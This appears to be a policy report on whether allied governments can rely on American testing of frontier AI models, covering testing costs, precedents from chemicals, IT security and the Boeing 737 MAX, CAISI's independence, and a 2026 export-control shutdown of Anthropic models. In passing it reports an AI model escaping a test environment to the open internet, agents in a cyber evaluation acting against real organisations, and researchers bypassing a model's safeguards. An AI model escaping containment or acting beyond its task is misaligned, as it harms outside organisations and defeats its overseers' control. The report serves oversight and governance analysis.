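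Even $12.5 million is very little for the largest developers, which take in tens of billions of dollars a year. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in that much in just over two hours. The same sum would cover about seven hours of the computing that Anthropic agreed to buy from xAI. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, it would be 2.5% of that revenue, enough to influence where the developer launches. Recognition would therefore matter most to smaller companies, including some that allies would like to see grow at home.

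The saving also doesn't go to everyone. If developers pay for tests and regulators pay for checks, developers save $15 million and five regulators spend a total of $2.5 million. Most of the benefit would go to American companies, while allied regulators would do the checking. An ally saves public money only if it would otherwise have paid for the test itself, as Britain does through AISI.

The formula also holds only if a foreign report replaces the whole domestic test. If it replaces only a share *s*, the saving is (*n* − 1)(*st* − *r*). The EU's code of practice covers four main risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to reporter.gr's *Βρυξέλλες*, Virkkunen has stressed that European law already makes companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic assess and limit the risk of losing control of a model. The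 classified American benchmark covers only cyber capability. If every ally tested for all four risks and each risk accounted for a quarter of the cost, accepting the American cyber result would save $1.25 million across the five allies, a tenth of the original figure. CAISI's own tests would replace more of the domestic test, because they also cover biology and chemistry.

When *s* falls below *r*/*t*, which is one sixth in this example, checking the foreign report costs more than it saves.

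### Delay and repeated handling

Delay could cost a developer far more than testing does. Suppose each of the six jurisdictions needs 30 days to test the model, and checking another government's report takes five days.

| Arrangement | Days before release | Tests of the model | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tests in series | 180 | 6 | $18 million |
| Six tests in parallel | 30 | 6 | $18 million |
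| One test, then five checks in parallel | 35 | 1 | $5.5 million |

A company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns about $137 million a day. If a new model would raise that by a tenth, each day of delay costs the company nearly $14 million in revenue, more than recognition saves it in testing costs. Cutting the wait from 180 days to 30 would be worth about $2 billion, although some customers would only postpone their spending.

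A six-month queue would also hurt the public by delaying defenders' preparations. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber ability by roughly four to seven months, so the queue could use up most or all of the time defenders have before open-weight models catch up. Governments could still give defenders the model during the tests, but an ally at the back of the queue would rely on others to do so.

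Yet in the table, testing in parallel takes five days less than waiting for one government's report and then checking it, so speed is not a reason for recognition. If governments agreed to start on the same day, they would remove nearly all the delay without accepting each other's findings. The order in which governments get a model is a political choice, as the White House showed in 2026 when it asked companies to withhold new models from AISI until American testers had finished.

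The better argument for testing once is that it reduces the risk of an accident. Evaluators often need a model with its safeguards off, and six government teams would have six sets of credentials to protect and six sandboxes from which an agent could escape. If each team had a 1% chance of a serious accident, independent of the others, the chance of at least one would be just under 6%. The 1% is invented, but the worry is reasonable because agents in an AISI cyber evaluation have already acted against real organisations. Testing in parallel wouldn't reduce this risk, because it involves as many teams as testing in series.

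However, five teams that never test the model themselves cannot notice what the first team missed. Governments could still catch some of these oversights by having a second team repeat only the most important tests. In the example, two tests and four checks would cost $8 million, and the chance of an accident would be about 2%.

### Chemicals and IT security

The OECD has run a system of this kind for chemicals, called Mutual Acceptance of Data, since 1981. A member must accept safety data from another member if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice. Governments inspect the laboratories and accept each other's inspections. Several countries outside the OECD, including India and Brazil, have joined on the same terms.

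Members accept the data but decide for themselves how to respond. One government can ban a pesticide and another can allow it after reading the same study. For frontier models, members would accept an American measurement of how often a model completes an attack, but would not have to accept an American judgement that the model is safe enough to release.

The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year, about twice its 2010 estimate. The OECD calculated this from the number of tests companies would otherwise have repeated, which is less solid than a before-and-after comparison but still good evidence that recognition can save substantial money across thousands of substances. Frontier developers release far fewer models, so they have fewer tests over which to spread the cost of setting up a similar system.

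Chemical tests also stay useful for longer than AI tests. A laboratory can use much the same fish test for decades, and the substance being tested does not change from one laboratory to the next. AISI needed five months to build a test that the best models soon passed every time, and a model's score depends on the tools and computing power it gets. Members of an AI arrangement would have to agree on new tests far more often than chemists do.

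The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which covers the security of IT products such as firewalls and operating systems, is a closer match. It grew out of a 1998 agreement between the United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany. Licensed laboratories examine a product against published criteria, a national authority certifies the result, and the other members recognise the certificate. The criteria include seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, with higher levels requiring a deeper examination of how the product works.

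Members have to recognise each other's certificates only at the lower assurance levels. They originally recognised certificates up to EAL4. Since a 2014 revision, they have had to recognise them only up to EAL2, unless the laboratory used requirements that the members wrote together for that type of product. Those joint requirements can go up to EAL4. Above these limits, each member decides for itself whether to recognise a certificate, and it can also refuse one on national security grounds. Some European governments recognised each other's certificates up to EAL7 for a few products, such as smart cards.

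The savings are harder to establish than for chemicals. The US Government Accountability Office said in 2006 that the American programme lacked good measures of its effectiveness. But Britain stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019 and now only accepts those issued by other members, which suggests that a government can gradually give up its own assessments once it can rely on those of others.

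The arrangement is a discouraging precedent for frontier models because even close allies with long experience of sharing secrets recognise only each other's routine examinations, not the deep ones. Tests of an unreleased model without safeguards are much more like the deep ones. The smart card agreement is slightly more encouraging because it suggests that a small group can go further if it picks a narrow subject and writes the requirements together.

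### The US–EU commitment on cybersecurity

In the joint statement of 21 August 2025, the United States and the EU said that they "will commit to negotiate a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity". The commitment has no deadline and does not mention AI models. The Council of the EU later described the subject as cybersecurity certification, which suggests the agreement would cover certificates for products and services.

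DIGITALEUROPE wants the two sides to start with radio equipment, because the 1998 agreement already lets American bodies assess it and the joint statement confirms that this includes cybersecurity. Negotiators would list the products covered, compare the requirements and test methods, and decide which reports each side could reuse. They would also agree on how to approve assessment bodies and remove bad ones. If this worked, they could extend it to other products.

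A first deal along these lines would soon need revising, because the EU's cybersecurity rules for radio equipment apply only until 11 December 2027, when the broader Cyber Resilience Act replaces them. Some of the work would carry over, since the EU is reusing technical standards from the old rules.

There is little sign that the work has begun. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) wrote in May of an "urgent need to start working" on the agreement and in June was still asking both sides to launch a programme. The Council of the EU's June stocktake, *An International Digital Strategy for the European Union* (2026), lists cyber dialogues with Ukraine, Britain, Japan and Brazil but does not mention the American agreement. The last EU–US Cyber Dialogue took place in December 2023.

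The wider trade deal has moved faster. The European Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 440 votes to 151 (Stan, 2026, *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*). A month later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and BusinessEurope welcomed the deal's implementation and a new US-EU Technology Dialogue that would cover AI governance (*Joint Statement*, 2026). They asked for mutual recognition of standards where possible but did not mention the cybersecurity agreement.

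Relations have since worsened. On 23 July, US trade representative Jamieson Greer objected to a European fine of nearly $1 billion on Google in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026). DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) reports that negotiations on an agreement under the CLOUD Act, a US law on access to electronic evidence, froze that year. In late November, after the US announced new tariffs on 14 economies, the EU asked it to respect the 2025 joint statement, according to ABC Color's *La UE pide a EE. UU. que no le imponga limitar exportaciones* (2026).

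The German Marshall Fund proposes using the cybersecurity agreement as the basis for a transatlantic working group on frontier AI. That basis is weak because nobody has negotiated the agreement yet, and an agreement about certified radio equipment would not cover unreleased models. Officials could act on DIGITALEUROPE's more modest proposal without waiting for a treaty. It calls for the two sides to restart the Cyber Dialogue and use it to compare what they have learned about giving defenders access to models with strong cyber abilities.

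### Why a secret benchmark is hard to accept

Even under a finished recognition agreement, the American review of frontier models would be of little use for judging compliance with European law. Under Executive Order 14409, officials use the classified benchmark to decide which models fall within the voluntary review. That decision does not establish whether a developer has reduced the model's risks enough, as the EU's AI Act requires.

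EU law also obliges the Commission to give reasons for its decisions. Before it fines a developer under the AI Act, it must share its preliminary findings and let the developer respond, and the developer can then challenge the fine in court. If the Commission restricted a model for failing an American test, the developer would ask which tasks the model had completed and what the threshold was. The Commission could not answer if the US government had given it only the result.

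The EU's highest court dealt with a similar problem in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU froze because the United Nations had put him on a terrorism sanctions list. In 2008 the court annulled the freeze on his assets, partly because the EU had not told him the evidence against him. The EU listed him again with a short summary of reasons. In 2013 the court ruled against the EU again, holding that judges must check whether evidence supports the stated reasons. Security can justify withholding some evidence from the person concerned, but if an authority cannot show it even to the judges, they must decide on the evidence they have.

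An asset freeze affects a person more harshly than a sales restriction affects a company, so a court might review a restriction on an AI model less strictly. But the Commission would face the same difficulty as in Kadi's case, defending someone else's conclusion without the evidence.

Favourable American results would cause less trouble because a developer has no reason to appeal against them, but others might still object, and the regulator would have to defend its trust in a foreign process. *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* (Scott, 2026) describes similar disputes over personal data. European companies can send data to the United States under a transatlantic agreement only if American protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The EU's highest court struck down one such agreement in 2015 and its replacement in 2020. Critics of the third object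 that it rests on an executive order instead of legislation and gives Europeans weaker rights of appeal than Americans. The frontier model review also rests on an executive order, and RUSI points out that outsiders cannot see its criteria.

Secrecy also reduces the savings because it raises *r*, the formula's term for the cost of checking a foreign report. A regulator that cannot see how the Americans ran a test can check the result only by running its own, so *r* rises to about *t* and the saving disappears. Doubts about the quality of the American work would raise *r* further.

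Recognition would not require Washington to publish its test questions. An American laboratory could run a European test with published criteria, as American bodies already do for radio equipment, and give the Commission a report to quote in court. The classified benchmark could still serve as a warning. If American officials told the Commission privately that a model was unusually good at breaking into networks, the Commission could order its own evaluation and base any decision on that. The Commission would then know which model to test first, although it would save no money on the test itself.

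## Whether American findings can be relied on

The Commission could use a private American warning in this way only if it had reason to believe the warning. Relying on another government's evaluation means acting on the result without repeating the test. An ally should want stronger evidence for an all-clear than for a warning, because an ally that believes a false all-clear may put a dangerous model into its hospitals, while one that believes a false warning wastes a few weeks on repairs or tests it didn't need.

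American findings could mislead an ally in three ways. The evaluators might test badly, test well for risks that matter little to the ally, or find something serious and not tell the ally.

### How well CAISI tests

The best public evidence of CAISI's competence is its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, describes the method in enough detail for another institute to repeat much of it. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made the model look weak. It ran nine tests in five fields, and two of the tests used questions that aren't public. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

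CAISI combined the scores with a method based on item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who sit different questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δⱼ − θᵢ)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and ability is reported on a scale where a 200-point lead roughly triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

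By this measure DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models, but the gap varied a great deal by subject.

| Ability | Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| Rewriting software in another programming language | PortBench | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private questions | 79% | 46% |
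| Advanced science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 97% |

The two models could be near equals for a university's purposes but not for a defence ministry's. An ally should ask for the separate score in each field, because the combined score weights all five fields equally and no government cares about them equally.

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's model was eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own figures put it only about two months behind. Epoch AI estimated that same month that open models lagged by four months on average. Public tests seem to understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so CAISI's use of some private tests could account for most of the difference between its estimate and Epoch AI's. This is a fairly good sign that CAISI's figure is honest, even though an ally might suspect an American agency of playing down a Chinese rival.

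CAISI also acknowledges that the field is immature. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which accompanied draft guidance in January 2026, CAISI wrote that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge" and that automated tests cannot meet every purpose. NIST has also written that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid.

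CAISI's resources are much weaker than its methods. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who wants to give the centre a permanent legal basis, thinks it will need closer to $100 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funds at about $15 million because it counts half of a two-year federal loan. It says Britain's AISI has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. AISI had roughly 100 employees in May, so CAISI probably has about 30.

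Those 30 people seem to be capable. Transformer writes that many people consider them some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and they include Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's language models. But the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that AISI had found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, so this is only weak evidence that it missed the weaknesses.

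Its leadership has been less stable. The administration removed Collin Burns in April, four days after he took over. The White House had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. In November the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still had no permanent head. Allies have reason to worry if the White House cares more about a director's former employer than about his skill at testing.

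None of this evidence applies to the classified cyber benchmark, because outsiders cannot see how the NSA and its partners test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The NSA has deep expertise in hacking, so its tests may well be better than CAISI's, but an ally would have to take that on trust.

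### Which risks the tests cover

The classified cyber benchmark does not cover biological weapons, so an ally worried about them would have to rely on CAISI, whose work beyond hacking has grown. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale AI built it with CAISI and tested about 30 frontier models on it in 2026. The best models were right about two thirds of the time. They also answered most of the questions that they had themselves identified as open to misuse.

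In November the centre asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", or how much a model adds to what someone could already do (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). Health and interior ministries need to know this most, since a model that recites textbook chemistry may add little to what a poisoner could find in a library.

Loss of control gets less attention. CAISI's remit, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and the examples given do not include a model that acts against its operators' wishes. In July, for instance, CAISI and AISI assessed the hacking ability of the Chinese model Kimi K3. In August the model escaped from another organisation's test environment and reached the open internet, according to a letter to the Commerce Secretary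 from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026). The July assessment was unlikely to predict the escape because it dealt with how well the model could attack when told to.

Testing agents for such behaviour is also difficult. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check only whether the booking is correct, so they miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. He says no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world. An ally would therefore find this gap in most countries' tests, including American ones.

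American evaluators have little reason to cover other languages and legal systems. In late 2025 NIST included MMMLU, a general-knowledge exam in several languages, in its evaluation of an earlier Kimi model, but did not include it among its nine tests for DeepSeek V4. Even a translated exam wouldn't show whether a model's safeguards hold in Korean or whether it gives sound advice on Dutch tenancy law. Allies are better placed to do this work and will have to do it themselves.

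The August review reportedly exempts open-weight models, and CAISI only partly fills that gap. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) suggests the administration exempted them to help the United States compete with China. CAISI's remit for comparing capabilities refers to "U.S. and adversary" systems. An open model from France's Mistral is neither, so a European government that runs one is unlikely to get an American report on it.

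### Whether unwelcome results get out

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the new executive order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's report, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, and CAISI expected to keep testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the report when asked about it, saying that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

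The report that the government ordered CAISI not to publish is probably accurate, although no public document contains the order. The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Khanna asked in August why the government had blocked CAISI's reports, and in November the Associated Press wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

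The halt was not complete, though. On 23 July NIST published the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit browser flaws, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the American models did so about 20 times. But the assessment refers to the American models only as "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", without naming them.

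CAISI also stopped publishing some findings that would embarrass China, so protecting American companies can't be the whole explanation. It used to report how closely Chinese models' answers matched the Communist Party's positions. Khanna complained that its latest evaluations left this out, although such work was part of the administration's own AI plan.

Officials may still share results with allies privately during a halt to publication, but the halt makes that sharing harder to judge. The August framework adds to this problem because, as Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute points out, the public cannot check the quality or relevance of its benchmarks. The White House did not reply when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private.

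An ally might learn something from the reports it doesn't receive. Suppose American agencies test 100 models, of which 20 have a serious weakness, and send the ally all 80 favourable reports but only 10 of the 20 unfavourable ones. If the ally knows which models the agencies tested, it can treat each of the 10 missing reports as a warning.

Now suppose the agencies also hold back 30 of the favourable reports for ordinary reasons, such as protecting a developer's trade secrets. The ally is missing 40 reports, and 10 of those models have a weakness. That 25% rate is close to the 20% among all the models, so a missing report is no longer much of a warning. If the ally doesn't know which models the agencies tested, it can't count the missing reports. Allies are roughly in this position now, because NIST has not listed all of CAISI's evaluations.

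### Industry's contact and its examiner

CAISI has to help the companies it tests. The U.S. Department of Commerce has made it industry's "primary point of contact" in government and has also told it to evaluate American and adversary models. Critics see a conflict of interest, because a body that wants good relations with OpenAI may hesitate to report that OpenAI's model is dangerous, and because the Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth. The Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that officials had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office as well. Some critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think closer ties could bring the centre more money and influence.

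More troubling for an ally, CAISI's remit also includes a duty to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The European Commission would thus be asking for evidence from a body whose duties include arguing against the Commission's rules. A CAISI report that gave the Commission grounds to restrict an American model would conflict with that duty.

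The best reply to these criticisms is that testing is voluntary, so developers will share more with a body they trust than with one they fear. Budd argues something similar when he calls NIST's experts "a trusted resource" for American developers. The EU's AI Office, which can fine companies, has found them more reluctant to share information.

The reply explains well enough how CAISI learns unwelcome facts, but it gives no reason to expect CAISI to pass them on. Britain's experience also suggests that an evaluator can keep developers' trust without its findings staying secret, because AISI works closely with developers and they still published weaknesses it had found.

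An ally can partly allow for the conflict of interest by asking whom a finding helps. If CAISI warns that an American model can hack into power stations, the ally should generally believe it, since CAISI has little to gain from inventing the problem. Favourable reports on American models and unfavourable ones on Chinese models deserve more checking.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have faced this problem for longer. Under an agreement that took effect in 2011, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the American Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) each relied on the other's tests "to the maximum extent practicable" when approving the other's aircraft, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing 737 MAX to Fly Again in Europe, Angering Some Crash Relatives* (2021). Over the years, EASA became less involved in projects that the FAA had approved.

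One of those projects was the Boeing 737 MAX. Its new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. When the sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down repeatedly. Two aircraft crashed within six months, killing 346 people (AIN, *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service*, 2021). Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019.

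EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains what went wrong when the agency relied on American findings. When EASA first approved the aircraft, nobody had adequately informed it that MCAS was new or critical to safety. Boeing had also made poor assumptions about how pilots would react to a failure. European engineers may have been capable of spotting the danger, but a regulator that checks only parts of a design needs to know which parts to check.

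EASA then spent more than 20 months on its own review. It examined the whole flight control system instead of just MCAS, audited Boeing and the company that supplied the flight computer, and put its own pilots in simulators and test aircraft. Through this wider review, EASA identified a risk that damage to one bundle of wires could also force the nose down, which the original certification should have ruled out. It also confirmed in simulator sessions that an emergency procedure gave the crew too much to do. EASA still relied partly on other authorities' tests for one kind of failure, because the pandemic limited its access to Boeing's simulator.

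Europe cleared the MAX in January 2021, about two months after the United States. Patrick Ky, EASA's director, said the agency would make its own assessment of safety-critical systems in future and warned that this would delay certification, Travel Weekly reported. But EASA did not go back to certifying every American aircraft from scratch. A year and a half later, *Aircraft Certification* (2022), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the agreement still let the two agencies streamline their checks of each other's approvals.

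Recognition probably survived because both sides needed it. Europe sells Airbus aircraft in the United States, and the FAA could have responded to stricter European checks by checking Airbus more strictly. The FAA also let outsiders examine its work. Boeing's *Changes to the 737 MAX / Validation* describes a joint review of the original certification by experts from nine foreign authorities, the FAA and NASA. EASA had the engineers to do its own tests and the legal power to keep the aircraft grounded until it was satisfied.

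Few allies have that position in AI. Most have no frontier developer whose models Washington needs them to approve, and many have no law that would keep an American model off their market. The error in the MAX also became obvious after two crashes with the same cause. If an American evaluation missed a model's hacking ability, an ally might suffer a series of computer break-ins and never connect them with the evaluation's mistake.

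### Which checks an ally would need

The lesson of MCAS is that an ally first needs to know what to look at. It could ask Washington for a confidential register with an entry for each model, made when testing begins. Each entry would list the risks that evaluators plan to test for and any ability or safeguard that earlier models lacked, but it would not need to include results. The ally could then tell when a report was missing, and evaluators could not quietly leave out a test with awkward results.

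Repeating a sample of tests would show whether the results are right. If a share *e* of American results is wrong and the ally repeats *k* tests chosen at random, its chance of catching at least one error is

1 − (1 − *e*)^*k*,

as long as a repeated test always exposes the error. With one result in ten wrong, ten repeats would catch an error 65% of the time. With one in a hundred wrong, they would do so less than 10% of the time. Random checks are therefore good at exposing careless work but would probably miss a single suppressed result. Like EASA, an ally should spend most of its effort on the tests where a mistake would do the most harm.

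An ally checking American results would have to allow for luck, since two honest institutes that give a model ten attempts each can easily get different success rates. More attempts under the same conditions would reduce the problem, but reading the American records of each run would often be even better. An evaluator can see from them whether a model cheated or someone misconfigured the network, without needing access to the model.

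Ten repeat evaluations of an unreleased American model would be a lot to ask of the developer and the US government. An ally that could get only one or two should use them to check the results whose accuracy matters most to it.

Placing staff in the American team would help most with candour. Seconded evaluators would see tests that nobody wrote up and hear colleagues argue about what a result meant. CAISI might welcome them, since three experienced people would add a tenth to its staff of 30. The arrangement would still depend on American goodwill. American officials could send the evaluators home or keep them out of sensitive meetings, and secrecy rules might forbid them to tell their own government what they had seen. An ally should settle in advance what its staff may report, and to whom.

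The classified benchmark requires a different check, because an ally can't repeat a test it isn't allowed to see. A few of its officials with security clearance could examine the tasks and the threshold. That would be realistic for Britain, Canada or Australia, which already share intelligence closely with the United States, but much harder for the EU as a whole. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the American standards independently. These centres already work for the Pentagon in secure facilities and take no money from developers. If they also published how often the benchmark misjudges a model, allies without clearance would benefit, though those allies would be relying on one American institution to vouch for another.

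## Whether American export control policy can be relied on

An ally could trust every American test result and still lose access to the models tested. The Commerce Department houses both CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls on American technology. In June 2026 Commerce used those controls to cut off every foreign user, including allied governments, from two of the world's most capable models.

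### How export law reached a hosted model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone supplies sensitive American goods, software or technology to a foreign buyer. Most of these controls are in published regulations that specify which items, destinations and customers require a licence, so allied governments can plan for them.

The regulations also treat giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Under this rule, a California company that shows a controlled chip design to a French engineer has exported it to France.

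Commerce can also tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China, often before publishing a broader rule. An ally can't look these letters up and may learn of one only when a product becomes unavailable.

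The letter that Anthropic received in June applied this tool to all foreign nationals everywhere, which Just Security calls unprecedented. The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter did not explain why that rule would apply to users from other countries, such as a Canadian bank.

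The essay also questions whether letting someone use a hosted model counts as exporting it. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's parameters and code stay with the developer. BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory can collect enough answers to train an imitation. This practice is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of it. But the deemed-export rule already exempts compiled software, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code. The essay makes a fairly persuasive case that Commerce stretched the rule.

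That is little comfort to an ally, because Anthropic obeyed the letter within hours and a court case takes months. One company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls. Commerce also seems to be claiming more authority over remote access. In November it issued a rule on foreign companies that rent computing power from data centres abroad. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously supported a bill to give it this authority, apparently because BIS thought it needed legislation.

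The November rule concerns chips, but it also deleted the Biden administration's control on model parameters, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Although Commerce had never enforced that control, its removal leaves allies with less published law to consult and makes another private letter the most likely way for Commerce to restrict a model.

### Eighteen days in June

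On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to some members of Project Glasswing.

Anthropic received a US government directive at 5:21 pm on Friday, 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and one other model, and it applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models remained available.

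The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later said that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. If the method had unlocked the model's full hacking ability, attackers anywhere could have used it, and allied hospitals and banks would have been among the targets.

Anthropic denied that the method did this. It said the flaws were minor and that models already on public sale could find them too. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness of this size, developers could release almost nothing new. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's later tests, several weaker models could identify the same flaws.

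Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but it reported that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards before and after it improved them and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is decent support, although it reached the public through Anthropic. The government has not published evidence that would let outsiders judge who was right.

For an ally, the lack of a clear standard for imposing and lifting controls is a bigger problem than the possibility that these controls were a mistake. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 18 June to ask what evidence he had required and what would persuade him to lift the controls. They also asked whether Commerce had judged other companies' models by the same test (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).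 Since members of Congress had to ask, a ministry in Warsaw could hardly have predicted the shutdown.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June Commerce dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a new letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic describes these organisations as American. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos 5.

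Fable 5 came back with a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the US government wider early access to future models, staff to help its evaluators and computing power for its research. The published commitments include nothing comparable for allied governments, although it was their citizens whom the letter had named.

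Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" fits poorly with the executive order issued ten days before the shutdown, whose testing section disclaims any authority for mandatory preclearance. Axios reported that Commerce also kept the power to withdraw access again.

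In July, CNBC's sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of organisations that receive their strongest cyber models. A White House official replied that taking part was voluntary and that the government does not approve releases, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. If the sources are right, an ally that makes a deal directly with a developer also needs the US government's agreement.

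### Allied reactions and the trusted partner scheme

Allied politicians mostly concluded that they should depend less on American models. Mark Carney said nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be wrong to accept the situation without diversifying. Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, said the United States had a "kill-switch" over essential technologies and was willing to use it. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been piloting the model when it was shut off. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* collected these reactions.

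The immediate damage was probably smaller than the reactions suggest. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few hospitals could have come to rely on it. Cyber defenders had a stronger complaint. The German Marshall Fund reports that within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions. It also judged that trust between European and American cyber professionals held up.

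The shutdown came three days before the G7 summit in Évian. At the opening dinner, leaders talked mainly to Lutnick about letting "trusted partners" use the models, The Nightly reported (*Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*, 2026). A source said the partners could be countries or companies. Unlike the executive order's trusted partners, this limited group would have been exempt from the ban on foreign nationals, diplomats told Reuters (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026).

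President Macron led the talks and said on 17 June that he expected progress within weeks, according to Reuters' *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026). RUSI judged that the summit produced nothing conclusive. Commerce then lifted the ban, so partners no longer needed an exemption, and no agreement on a scheme has become public. But the allies would need an exemption in the next dispute, when Washington would again be deciding under pressure.

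### What access is worth if it might end

An ally has to spend money before it knows how long its access will last. A health ministry that builds its records system around an American model pays for the software, the training and the safety checks in the first year or two, and gets the benefits over the following decade. If access ends in the third year, most of that money will have been wasted.

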